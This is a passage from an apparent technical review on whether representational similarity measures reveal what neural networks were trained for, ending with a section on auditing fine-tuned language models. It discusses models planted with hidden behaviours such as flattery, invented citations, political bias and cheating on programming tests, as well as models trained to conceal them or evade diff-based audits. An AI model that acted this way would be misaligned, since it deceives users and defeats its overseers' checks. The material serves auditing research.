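But the method failed to match two networks trained for the same task on different pictures. Dwivedi and Roig trained a small network on Pascal VOC photographs to label every pixel with the kind of object it belonged to. The Taskonomy collection contained a network for the same task, but the new network was less similar to that one than to most of the networks for three-dimensional and other recognition tasks. Choosing the closest reference would therefore have identified the wrong task. Dwivedi and Roig attributed this to the difference between indoor scenes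 and Pascal VOC photographs. The new network's small size was probably not the reason, since small networks had given the expected rankings on indoor scenes.

The reference networks should therefore be trained on images similar to the unknown network's training images if the comparison is to identify its task. Researchers who train their own networks can arrange this. But someone examining a network of unknown origin may not know its objective or its training data, and a reference network that matches it on one may differ on the other.

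### Objectives missing from the list

A search for the closest reference network always finds one, even when none of the references shares the unknown network's objective. If the reference objectives are category, distance and translation, the search will assign a network trained on rotation to one of those three.

One remedy is to allow the answer "none of these". Researchers could measure how similar networks with the same objective usually are, and reject a match that falls well below that level. In the invented example, a network with a CKA of 0.60 to both references would be four standard deviations below the similarity expected for either objective, so it probably learned something else.

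However, two networks can have low similarity even when they were trained on the same kind of objective. Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, compared 14 vision networks using CKA calibrated against shuffled pictures. Two had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, and the other 12 had mostly learned from labels or by matching copies of a photograph. The 12 had an average similarity of 0.865 to one another, but the two reconstruction networks, one a transformer and the other convolutional, had a similarity of only 0.116. If we had rejected low matches, we would have wrongly concluded that these two had different objectives.

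Radwan also reports that calibrated CKA can serve as a fingerprint. Given one pair of related networks and one unrelated pair, it scored the related pair higher 92% of the time. But "related" could mean that the networks were the same kind of model, had the same architecture or came from the same original network, so the figure doesn't measure how often the method identifies objectives. In a separate test with altered copies of known networks, the fingerprint matched only four of eight to the right original.

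High similarity can also mislead. Wu and colleagues included two masked autoencoders in their set of 35 networks, so they could see that these landed among supervised ones. If the set had contained no masked autoencoders, someone testing one as an unknown network might well have concluded that it had learned from labels. A cut-off would not have prevented this mistake if the match was close enough to pass. To measure how often this happens, researchers could remove every network with a given objective from the reference set, test those networks as unknowns, and count how many the method wrongly assigns to one of the remaining objectives.

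## Which tests separate objectives that similarity leaves tied?

When an unknown network resembles several reference networks about equally, researchers need pictures and measurements for which the candidate objectives predict different results. More pictures of the same kind may not help. Suppose that every kettle in a test set is close to the camera and every calculator is far away. A network that represents only distance and one that represents only category will separate the same pictures, so their RDMs will be identical. Adding distant kettles and nearby calculators makes the two RDMs differ.

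In photographs, many properties vary together, and researchers often don't know which ones.

### High scores from the wrong feature

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed how misleading such correlations can make RSA results. They used recordings from macaque IT and the 3,200 images the monkeys had seen, which showed rendered objects from eight categories.

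1. They reduced the IT data to one typical distance for each pair of categories, which gives 28 distances.
2. They searched for eight positions in the picture, one per category, whose distances from each other followed the distances in IT. They started from random positions and adjusted the promising ones, aiming for a rank correlation above 0.90.
3. They added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to every image, at the position assigned to its category.
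4. They trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, to name the categories in these images, starting from random weights.
5. They compared the last convolutional layer with IT.

These networks learned to use only the patch, and their accuracy was close to chance without it. Yet when the patch was present, their RSA score matched that of a VGG-16 trained to recognise objects, first in photographs and then in the unmodified images. The score was significantly lower when the patch positions didn't follow the distances in IT.

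Dujmović and colleagues built this confound deliberately, using the IT data, and the monkeys never saw any patches. Chance is unlikely to produce such a close match, but a further experiment makes accidental confounds more plausible. In it, they replaced the patches with single pixels, which they placed by hand to follow the category hierarchy. Pixels for animate things were close together, and so were those for faces. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels matched it less well. Many real features probably follow the same hierarchy, since two animals tend to be more alike in colour and texture, as well as in shape, than an animal and an aeroplane. But they acknowledge that the experiments don't show that such a confound produced any published score.

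All these networks learned to name categories, so their objectives were of the same kind. What they learned differed because their training images differed. RSA did not detect this difference, but removing the patch revealed it.

### Pictures that make models disagree

Removing a patch is easy if someone knows that it is there. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed a method that doesn't require a guess about which feature matters. It searches for an image that two models classify differently. For example, to find an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B as a 3, it starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the score

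min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

where A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while B gives 0.80 to a 3 and 0.30 to a 7, the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. That is 0.70, just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues used as their threshold. People then judge the finished image. Since the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong about what people see.

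In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and the researchers correlated these ratings with those of nine models. The ratings correlated most strongly with those of a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best explains the picture. This model has a separate network for each digit, but that structure alone probably doesn't explain its success, because giving an ordinary classifier the same structure didn't make it more human-like.

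The second experiment used small photographs and comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. Two of its seven models shared the Wide-ResNet architecture. One learned only to label the photographs, while the other, called JEM, also learned to give high probability to images like those in the training set. JEM predicted the judgments of 60 people significantly better than the plain classifier did, and better than every other model. However, JEM also refined its input in 20 steps before answering, which may explain part of its advantage. A classifier that had first learned from a much larger set of photographs did best on the ordinary photographs alone, and none of the models reached the noise ceiling.

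A model can win such a contest and still be a poor model of people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used 1,008 controversial images to test four models designed to resist misleading changes to images. None agreed with people significantly more often than chance.

Behavioural data doesn't help much either if the models respond similarly to the stimuli. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated judgments from known models and tried to identify which model had produced them. Even with millions of judgments, each about three items, it identified the correct model less than 80% of the time.

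The method also needs models that produce the same kind of output. A distance network doesn't output categories, so its output can't conflict with a category network's over whether a picture shows a kettle. Researchers could fit a category readout to both, but the disagreements might then reflect the readouts more than the training.

### Pictures that a model treats as the same

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for inputs that a given model can't tell apart. They recorded a layer's activity for a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. The result is called a model metamer. In a feedforward network, every later layer also responds to the two images in nearly the same way, so the model gives both the same label. The researchers kept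 a metamer only if its label matched the original's and the two images produced far more similar activity than two random training images would.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise most of those made from early layers, but their accuracy was close to chance for those made from the last layers of standard networks. Many of these images looked like noise. Training had therefore made the networks insensitive to differences that matter to people.

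Changing the objective made little difference to whether people could recognise a network's metamers. People could barely recognise the late-layer metamers of three self-supervised ResNet-50s and one trained on labels. Training on images altered to mislead the network helped considerably more. So did an architectural change that reduced distortion when the network shrinks its internal images, though mainly in the middle layers. Failing the metamer test is therefore poor evidence about whether a network learned from labels.

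The information a network discards seems to depend heavily on the particular network, so showing one network's metamers to another may not reveal whether they share an objective. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, even though many of them had also learned to name objects. They also found that the metamers people recognised tended to be the ones other networks recognised.

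Researchers could reduce the influence of a single network's peculiarities by making metamers that match several networks with the same objective at once. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) uses joint constraints on models of the human visual cortex and studies whether the resulting images preserve the predicted responses across families of models. Researchers could similarly make metamers from the late layers of several distance networks and check what the images still have in common with the originals. If distance training determines what those layers keep, a new distance network should give the original and the metamer the same distance, but a category network might not give them the same label.

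### Ignoring a property or keeping it separate

A network that names objects can deal with distance in two ways. It can stop responding to distance, which is called invariance, or it can represent distance in directions of activity that don't interfere with category, which is called factorisation. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured both. They took 100 scenes and made ten versions of each in which only one property changed. The properties were the object's pose, the camera's viewpoint, the background and the lighting, for 4,000 images in all. For each property they computed

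invariance = 1 − (variance due to the property) / (variance due to everything)

factorisation = 1 − (the property's variance in directions used by other properties) / (the property's total variance)

To find the directions in which other properties change the responses, they averaged the responses to the ten versions of each scene and took the principal components that explained 90% of the variance across these averages.

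Suppose that changing the distance produces a variance of 2 and all changes together produce a variance of 10. Invariance to distance is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If 0.5 out of the variance of 2 lies in directions that other properties use, factorisation is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Rotating the whole code changes neither invariance nor factorisation.

The final layers of trained networks had higher factorisation for all four properties than an untrained ResNet-50 did. Invariance to background and lighting usually increased too, but invariance to pose and viewpoint decreased. "Pose" here included the object's position and size as well as its angle. Since many of these networks had learned to name objects, a strong response to spatial changes doesn't show that a network learned a spatial task.

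Networks with higher factorisation matched brain and behavioural data better across 12 datasets, while invariance to pose and viewpoint didn't predict a better match. The pattern held among ResNet-50s alone, so differences in architecture are unlikely to explain it. But the study looked for what brain-like networks have in common and did not test whether factorisation can identify an objective.

### Changing the code and watching the output

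All of these measures describe activity without showing whether the system uses it. Lindsey and Issa went further by altering factorisation in recordings from V4 and IT. They rotated the average responses to 64 objects so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. This reduced factorisation while preserving the amount of variance within and between objects, and a linear decoder became much worse at identifying the objects. Factorisation therefore affects how well a decoder fitted to the recordings can identify objects, but the test did not involve the monkeys' behaviour.

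In an artificial network, researchers can change the activity of a layer and let the remaining layers run. This intervention distinguishes the two-input position and category networks, whose hidden codes no similarity measure could tell apart, because it includes the readout, which the similarity measures leave out. For a face on the left, both hidden units have the value −1. Changing the second unit, which carries category, to +1 leaves the position network's output at −1 but changes the category network's output from −1 to +1.

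A large network needs more care. A linear decoder can find a direction that carries category information, but moving activity along it may also change information about shape or size. The altered activity may also be a pattern that no picture would produce, so the network's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Researchers can reduce the risk of unnatural patterns by copying the activity along that direction from the network's response to a real picture of another object. They should also make equally large changes in random directions, to check whether any disturbance of that size would affect the output as much.

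Electrical stimulation makes a cruder version possible in animals. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that stimulation guided by a model can steer what primates do in visual tasks.

### A test for distance against category

Combining these methods can test whether a network learned to report distance or category. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It uses rendered scenes like those of Xie and colleagues because the graphics engine can change one property while keeping the others constant.

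1. Train at least ten reference networks on each objective, with the same architecture and images but different random starts.
2. Render 100 scenes that none of the networks has seen. For each, make ten versions with the same object at ten distances, and ten versions with objects from ten categories at one distance. Keep the pose, background and direction from the camera constant.
3. Record the layer just before the output, where the networks should differ most. In each scene, measure the variance across the ten distances and across the ten categories, and average each over scenes.
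4. Using other images, fit linear readouts for distance and category to that layer, and test them on unfamiliar objects.
5. Record how the network's own output changes in both sets of pictures. Then alter the distance and category signals inside the network and record the output again.

The sensitivity measure is the share of the variance that comes from distance:

share = V(distance) / (V(distance) + V(category))

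The share depends on the distances and categories in the test, because moving an object from 2 metres to 20 changes the picture far more than moving it from 2 metres to 3. A share above 0.5 therefore doesn't by itself mean that distance matters more than category in the network. The share can be interpreted only by comparing it with the reference networks' shares on the same pictures. If the distance networks average 0.70, the category networks 0.20 and untrained networks 0.45, a share of 0.68 in the unknown network would be evidence of distance training, as long as scores vary little between random starts.

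| Measurement | Expected after distance training | Expected after category training |
|---|---|---|
| Late-layer sensitivity | Larger share from distance | Larger share from category |
| Linear readout | Good distance estimates for unfamiliar objects, weaker category labels | Good category labels at every distance, weaker distance estimates |
| The network's own output | Follows distance and changes little with category | Follows category and changes little with distance |
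| Altering the category signal | Little effect on the output | Changes the label |

The readout is probably the weakest of the four tests, because spatial networks learn about category without being trained on it. The sensitivity measure has a similar weakness. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that had to output two features of varying difficulty. RSA between these networks didn't cleanly reflect which features they shared, because their representations were biased towards some features. The size of the distance signal in a late layer may therefore be a poor guide to whether the output depends on it, which is a good reason to give more weight to the interventions.

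For a brain area, the animal's behaviour has to replace the network's output. Participants should judge both distance and category, because the existing behavioural benchmark, on which spatial networks score poorly, tests only category. A brain area might well support both judgments, so the design should allow for this result. High sensitivity and good readouts for both properties would suggest a system that serves both tasks, though a network trained on some third task could also show them.

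### Rival explanations

Even with a clear result in favour of distance, a network could have passed every test in the table by measuring only apparent size, which is a strong cue to distance in the images of Xie and colleagues. To check this, researchers could double both a kettle's size and its distance, which leaves its apparent size unchanged. If the original was 3 metres away and the network outputs 3 metres for both, it is relying on apparent size, even though it was trained to reduce error in distance.

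The choice of training images can also produce differences that look like effects of the objective. A category network trained only on objects at one distance isn't trained to ignore distance, so it may respond strongly to it. The reference networks should therefore include some category networks trained with a fixed distance and others trained with varied distances. Repeating the test with another architecture would show whether the late-layer difference depends on how a particular architecture combines information from different parts of the image.

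Contrastive learning is harder to rule out. As Xie and colleagues point out, matching different crops of a photograph may destroy spatial information, so a contrastive network could resemble a category network on all the late-layer measurements. A third set of pictures, which replaces one kettle with a different model of kettle, might distinguish the two networks. Category training rewards a network for treating the two kettles alike, while contrastive training rewards it for telling them apart. The rendered collection has enough object models for this test.

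### Functions and objectives

A more basic objection is that all these tests identify what a network does, and reveal its training objective only indirectly. The patch networks were trained on category labels, but tests would correctly show that they reported the position of a patch. Similarly, a network that reports apparent size may have been trained to report distance. In both cases, the obvious guess about the objective, based on what the network does, would be wrong.

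Reference networks partly answer this objection. Researchers can train networks on distance with these images, see that they come to rely on apparent size, and then treat the same reliance in an unknown network as a possible result of distance training. But training on apparent size itself could produce the same behaviour, and Braun and colleagues showed that the internal code need not distinguish between networks' objectives when their functions are the same.

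Some objectives can't be separated by any test of the finished network. In the earlier example, every boat in the training images floats on water. If no other training image contains water, the labels for boats and for water are identical, and training on either set with the same starting weights and procedure produces exactly the same network. Testing that network on a picture of a boat on a trailer can show whether it detects boats or water, but not which one its trainer intended.

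## What can similarity measures contribute to an audit?

Auditing a model means investigating it for properties that its developer hasn't disclosed or may not know about. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for medical questions, and an auditor can examine the chatbot's weights and internal activity. The auditor might ask four questions.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which model does it descend from? | Llama 2, a language model that anyone can download |
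| What data did the company tune it on? | Medical conversations, some containing bad advice |
| What was the training objective? | Predicting the next word in those conversations |
| What goal did it learn? | Pleasing the user, even when the user is wrong |

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. Tuning, or fine-tuning, means training an existing model further, usually on much less text. Two companies can tune the same model on the same conversations with different objectives, for example if one rewards the bad advice and the other penalises it. So answering one of the four questions doesn't settle the others.

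Similarity scores are most useful for determining whether one model descends from another. To learn what data a model was tuned on, auditors can use methods that also compare two models but interpret the difference instead of reducing it to a number. Both kinds of method give only indirect evidence about the training objective and the goal the model learned.

### Tracing a model's source

Some developers have presented a tuned copy of another group's model as their own. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to detect this with CKA. The method is to run the same 200 text samples through the suspected source and the suspect model, record the activity in a layer of each, and compute the CKA between the two recordings. A high score suggests that one model descends from the other.

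Models derived from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an average CKA of 0.9585 with it across layers, while unrelated models averaged 0.2361. The score also stayed high after drastic changes. It was 0.94 for a version that had lost most of its weights, and exactly 1 after the researchers reordered the units, because CKA ignores their order. Comparing the weights directly was much less reliable. The similarity between the source's weights and those of one mathematics model was only 0.03, while the two models' CKA was 0.998.

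A similarity score that stays high after extensive tuning can't show what the tuning did. A finance model tuned on 5 million tokens had a CKA of 0.9950 with Llama 2. Llemma, a mathematics model tuned on 700 billion tokens, or 140,000 times as many, had a slightly higher CKA of 0.9962.

In October 2026, Tang, Wu and colleagues argued in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that high CKA isn't good evidence of descent either. Part of the reason is that CKA can be high by chance when models have many more units than the test has samples. With 200 samples and 8,192 units, two sets of random numbers had a CKA of 0.976. A corrected version of CKA reduced this to 0.001.

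The correction solved only part of the problem. Tang and colleagues compared seven models from different families, none derived from another, and every pair still had a corrected CKA between 0.61 and 0.80. Copies of these models with random weights averaged 0.46, so architecture explains only part of the similarity. Training on similar text probably explains much of the rest. One Qwen3 model resembled an unrelated model from the older Qwen2.5 series (0.685) more than it resembled its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

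They then tested several methods on 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated pairs. At a cut-off of 0.5, Zhang and colleagues' method accepted all of them as related. That result makes the method look worse than it is. Related pairs had an average score of 0.889 and unrelated pairs 0.728, so a higher cut-off would reject many of the false matches. It would also miss some true matches if the scores overlap, as they did in a smaller test with 14 of the models.

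The two groups report very different scores for unrelated models, about 0.24 and 0.73, although both used 200 samples from the same collection of questions. Tang and colleagues mostly tested newer models, which may have converged more, but differences in how the groups extracted the activity could also contribute to the gap. Until someone explains it, an auditor should measure the scores of models known to be unrelated before interpreting a suspect's score.

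Tang and colleagues propose comparing how activity changes from layer to layer. If h is a model's activity for one text at layer l, the main quantity is

relative change = ‖h(l + 1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

For example, if the activity has length 10 and the next layer changes it by a vector of length 2, the relative change is 0.2. The fingerprint combines this with how the relative change varies between layers and how far the activity has moved from its starting point. At the same cut-off of 0.5, it classified all 770 pairs correctly. Two methods that compare weights also rejected every unrelated pair but missed 6% to 8% of the related ones. The perfect result comes from the group that designed the fingerprint, and it covers only seven families of models. Still, it suggests that similarity between codes isn't the best evidence even for descent.

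### Reading what changed

Once auditors know the source, they can obtain it and look for what the tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) presents a simple method for this, called the activation difference lens, that doesn't need the tuning data.

1. Run the base model and the tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, which have nothing to do with the tuning.
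2. In a middle layer, subtract the base model's activity from the tuned model's, and average the difference over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into tokens. One way is to insert it into a model that is repeating words and record which word comes out.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the tuned model's activity while it answers ordinary questions. This exaggerates whatever the tuning added.

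The researchers tried this on a model that had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers generated by another model with that preference. The difference translated into tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful such clues are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent that had to work out and describe what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. The others had learned harmful advice, a secret word for a guessing game, or a preference for cats. A separate model graded each description from 1 to 5.

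| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is for broad identification, which was a fairly low standard. For a model tuned on bad medical advice, an agent could get a grade of 2 by recognising either that the subject was medicine or that the advice was bad, whereas an auditor would need to know both. Even so, the differences clearly helped, since agents that had them but could send no prompts did far better than agents that could send 50 prompts without them.

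Newer methods describe the differences between models in words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system trained to turn a model's internal activity into text. When the system was applied to the difference in activity between a base model and a version tuned to keep a word secret, it named the word for most of the models tested. It could often do so from the activity at tokens that refer to the model, such as the label "assistant", before the tuned model had written anything.

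### What a similarity score leaves out

These methods have two advantages over a neural benchmark. The first is that an auditor can compare a tuned model with its base model unit by unit. The tuned model starts with the base model's weights, so each unit usually still has much the same function in both, and the auditor can subtract its activity in one model from its activity in the other. A network's units have no such one-to-one match with a brain's neurons.

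The second advantage is that the result of the subtraction can show what the difference is about. It is a direction of activity, which a researcher can translate into tokens or add back to the model to see its effect. A CKA of 0.97 shows that two codes differ a little, but not whether the difference concerns cats or medicine.

CKA can also miss the difference entirely. Suppose tuning adds the same vector to the model's activity for every text. Minder and colleagues measure this constant shift by averaging over texts, but CKA's centering step removes it, so the score is exactly 1. RSA with Euclidean distances also gives a perfect score, because moving every point by the same vector leaves the distances between them unchanged.

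A change that varies from text to text can be almost as hard to detect. Suppose that a base model's activity varies along 21 independent directions, 20 with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 0.1. Activity along the low-variance direction is positive when the user has made a true claim and negative when the claim is false, and the model uses it to decide whether to agree. Tuning makes activity along this direction follow the user's confidence instead, but leaves its variance and the other 20 directions unchanged.

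Over N prompts, each of the 20 unchanged directions adds N² to the numerator of CKA. If confident users are right no more often than hesitant ones, the changed direction adds nothing. All 21 directions count in the denominator, so after N cancels,

CKA = (20 × 1²) / (20 × 1² + 0.1²) = 20 / 20.01 ≈ 0.9995

One of the two models agrees with true claims, and the other agrees with confident users. If half the claims are true and half the users are confident, the models give opposite answers to half the prompts, yet their similarity score is almost perfect. The next table shows how the score depends on the variance of the changed direction.

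| Variance of the changed direction | Share of total variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.9995 |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.999995 |

The score hardly moves in the last two rows because CKA squares the variances. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the general rule. If noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a code, the CKA between the old code and the new one is approximately

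CKA ≈ (sum of the squared variances of the other components) / (sum of all the squared variances)

How far CKA drops is therefore a poor guide to how much a change matters. If the change in the first row were only along a direction that doesn't affect the output, it would be harmless but would still lower CKA about 95 times as much as the change that made the model agree with confident people.

Subtracting the two models' activity prompt by prompt would isolate the changed direction, since the other 20 cancel. But activation differencing would also miss the change if the auditor looked only at the average over prompts, because increases on some prompts would offset decreases on others. Real tuning is unlikely to affect only a single direction, but there is no reason to expect the directions that matter for safety to have the most variance.

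Cloos and colleagues found a similar problem with real recordings. They started with random numbers and adjusted them to be more similar to neural recordings from monkeys. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder identified which of the two the monkey was attending to less accurately from the adjusted numbers than from the recordings. The adjusted numbers matched the largest components of the recordings but missed smaller ones that carried task information.

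Similarity scores can still help an auditor decide where to look. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a base model with a tuned version on 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, and computes for each layer

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means the code changed more for harmful prompts. In one model with 3 billion parameters, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, which makes those layers a good place to start. Some early layers also had high ratios, but their code had hardly changed on either set, so those ratios were mostly noise. An auditor can't tell from the ratio whether the model became more or less willing to help with harmful requests. They would have to examine the layers or read the model's answers to find out.

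### Fainter traces

The 33 narrowly tuned models may have been unusually easy to interpret. All the tuning examples for a given model shared a subject, so the model could reduce its error by keeping that subject slightly active whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the difference from three models that had learned false facts. The models then did worse on their tuning data, and two of them did better on ordinary text, as one would expect if this constant difference was a kind of overfitting.

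Adding ordinary text to the tuning data greatly weakened the trace. When ordinary text made up half the data, agents on average could no longer identify even the broad subject. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well, so the trace may have weakened partly because they had learned less. The broad tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that success on narrowly tuned models may therefore be weak evidence about commercial models, whose tuning data cover many subjects.

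*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that handles mixed data better. It uses only the logits, the scores that the two models give each possible next token. For every position in a set of ordinary texts, it finds the 100 tokens whose scores the tuning raised most, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. A tuned model may never write "cake" in an article about football, but if tuning has moved "cake" from the 20,000th most likely next token to the 2,000th, the count can reveal that shift.

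This method found more relevant tokens than activation differencing at every mixture of data tested, including mixtures with twice as much ordinary text as tuning text. It also did well on a harder case, a model that researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer (a reward model scores another model's answers during training) and then trained to hide them. The tokens that rose most were related to about a third of these beliefs. Here too, the results depended on the choice of text. Spanish text raised the names of colours, because one belief was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word.

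The tokens identify a subject but not what the model learned about it. "Chocolate" was on the list because the model believed that reward models like recipes with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin", a programming language, because it believed that they dislike a certain feature in Kotlin code. Both words became more likely, even though one belief was about a preference and the other about an aversion. Kocher and colleagues could match the words to the beliefs because they had a list of all 52 beliefs. An auditor without that list would have to guess that chocolate matters and then design prompts to find out how.

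Someone could also train a model to evade these comparisons. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested methods that compare weights, activity or outputs on the same set of models with planted behaviours. Comparisons of activity and outputs failed against one kind of concealment, and comparisons of weights failed against another.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with ordinary answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections also appeared in the controls, so the methods had detected the subject of the tuning rather than the planted behaviour. A comparison with the base model alone can't reveal this kind of error, because any tuning makes a model differ from its base.

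### Models with planted behaviours

After finding out what text a model learned from, an auditor still has to work out what the model does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a test for this second step. They gave a large language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it, which made 56 models.

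An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings for a text, which the model under investigation then completed. It did not look inside the model under investigation.

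Tools that read or altered internal activity did less well, and their effect depended on how the models had been trained. On the easiest type of model, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest type, they lowered it by 3.8 percentage points, and no tool of any kind raised it by more than about 2 points. All of these tools examined one model without comparing it with its base, so AuditBench doesn't directly test activation or logit differencing. But it shows that it can be hard to get from internal evidence to a correct description of behaviour.

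One of the tools broke activity down into interpretable features. For a model that criticised proposals to regulate AI, it found features related to AI governance, and the agent's successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests, the tool found features related to competitive programming, but the agent didn't make the connection and kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better agent might narrow it, since theirs was a fairly small model.

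An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can also test for it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training between 3% and 25% of a model's weights to show the suspected behaviour. Models that already have the behaviour respond more strongly to this training. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were tuned from. The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour first, so the method would work best alongside one that suggests behaviours to test.

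None of these results shows what a model would pursue in a new situation, which is what an auditor wants to know about its learned goal. The graders checked whether a guess matched the behaviour the researchers had planted. A model trained to flatter people might have learned to seek approval, or only to open its answers with a compliment, and either would count as flattery. To distinguish them, an auditor needs situations where the two lead to different actions, such as when a user asks for blunt criticism.

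### Safety claims based on similarity

Suppose that a developer argues that a new model is safe because its code has a CKA of 0.99 with that of a trusted model. If the new model is a tuned version of the trusted one, we would expect a score like that whether the tuning was harmless or not. Say that 99% of safe tuned models and 97% of unsafe ones score above 0.95. (These numbers are invented.) An auditor who had put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10% should now put it at

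(0.10 × 0.97) / (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.8%

The score has barely changed the estimate. A high score is more surprising if the new model isn't derived from the trusted one, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest it may only mean that both models learned from similar text.

*Lie Detector* (2025) proposes finding planted behaviours by comparing models from different sources, and treats higher CKA as a sign that two models make similar decisions. It argues that a model trained on both an ordinary task and a hidden one must develop a different code from a model trained only on the ordinary task. This isn't true in general, since Braun and colleagues showed that networks with identical codes can compute different functions. But the method searches for inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour and compares the models on those, where their codes are much more likely to differ than on ordinary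 inputs. A low score on such inputs is a good reason to investigate further, while a high score is reassuring only if the search would have found inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour had there been one.

Similarity and safety can also change together during training. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports that as one model's RSA score rose from 0.06 to 0.24, the share of harmful requests that got past its safeguards fell from 24.2% to 15.1%. Late in training, the RSA score fell to about 0.20 and the share rose to 17.8%. This reversal makes it less likely that both simply drifted with time, but the training could have changed the model's representations and its behaviour separately. Even at the model's safest point, about one harmful request in seven got past its safeguards. The researchers measured that rate by testing the model with harmful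 requests, and the RSA score could not have replaced that test.

Resemblance to the brain is even weaker evidence. The benchmarks in this field mostly measure how sensory areas respond to pictures or sounds, and a system can process a scene much as a person does but use the result for any purpose. Even a perfect match would not establish good intentions, since people with very similar visual systems can want very different things.
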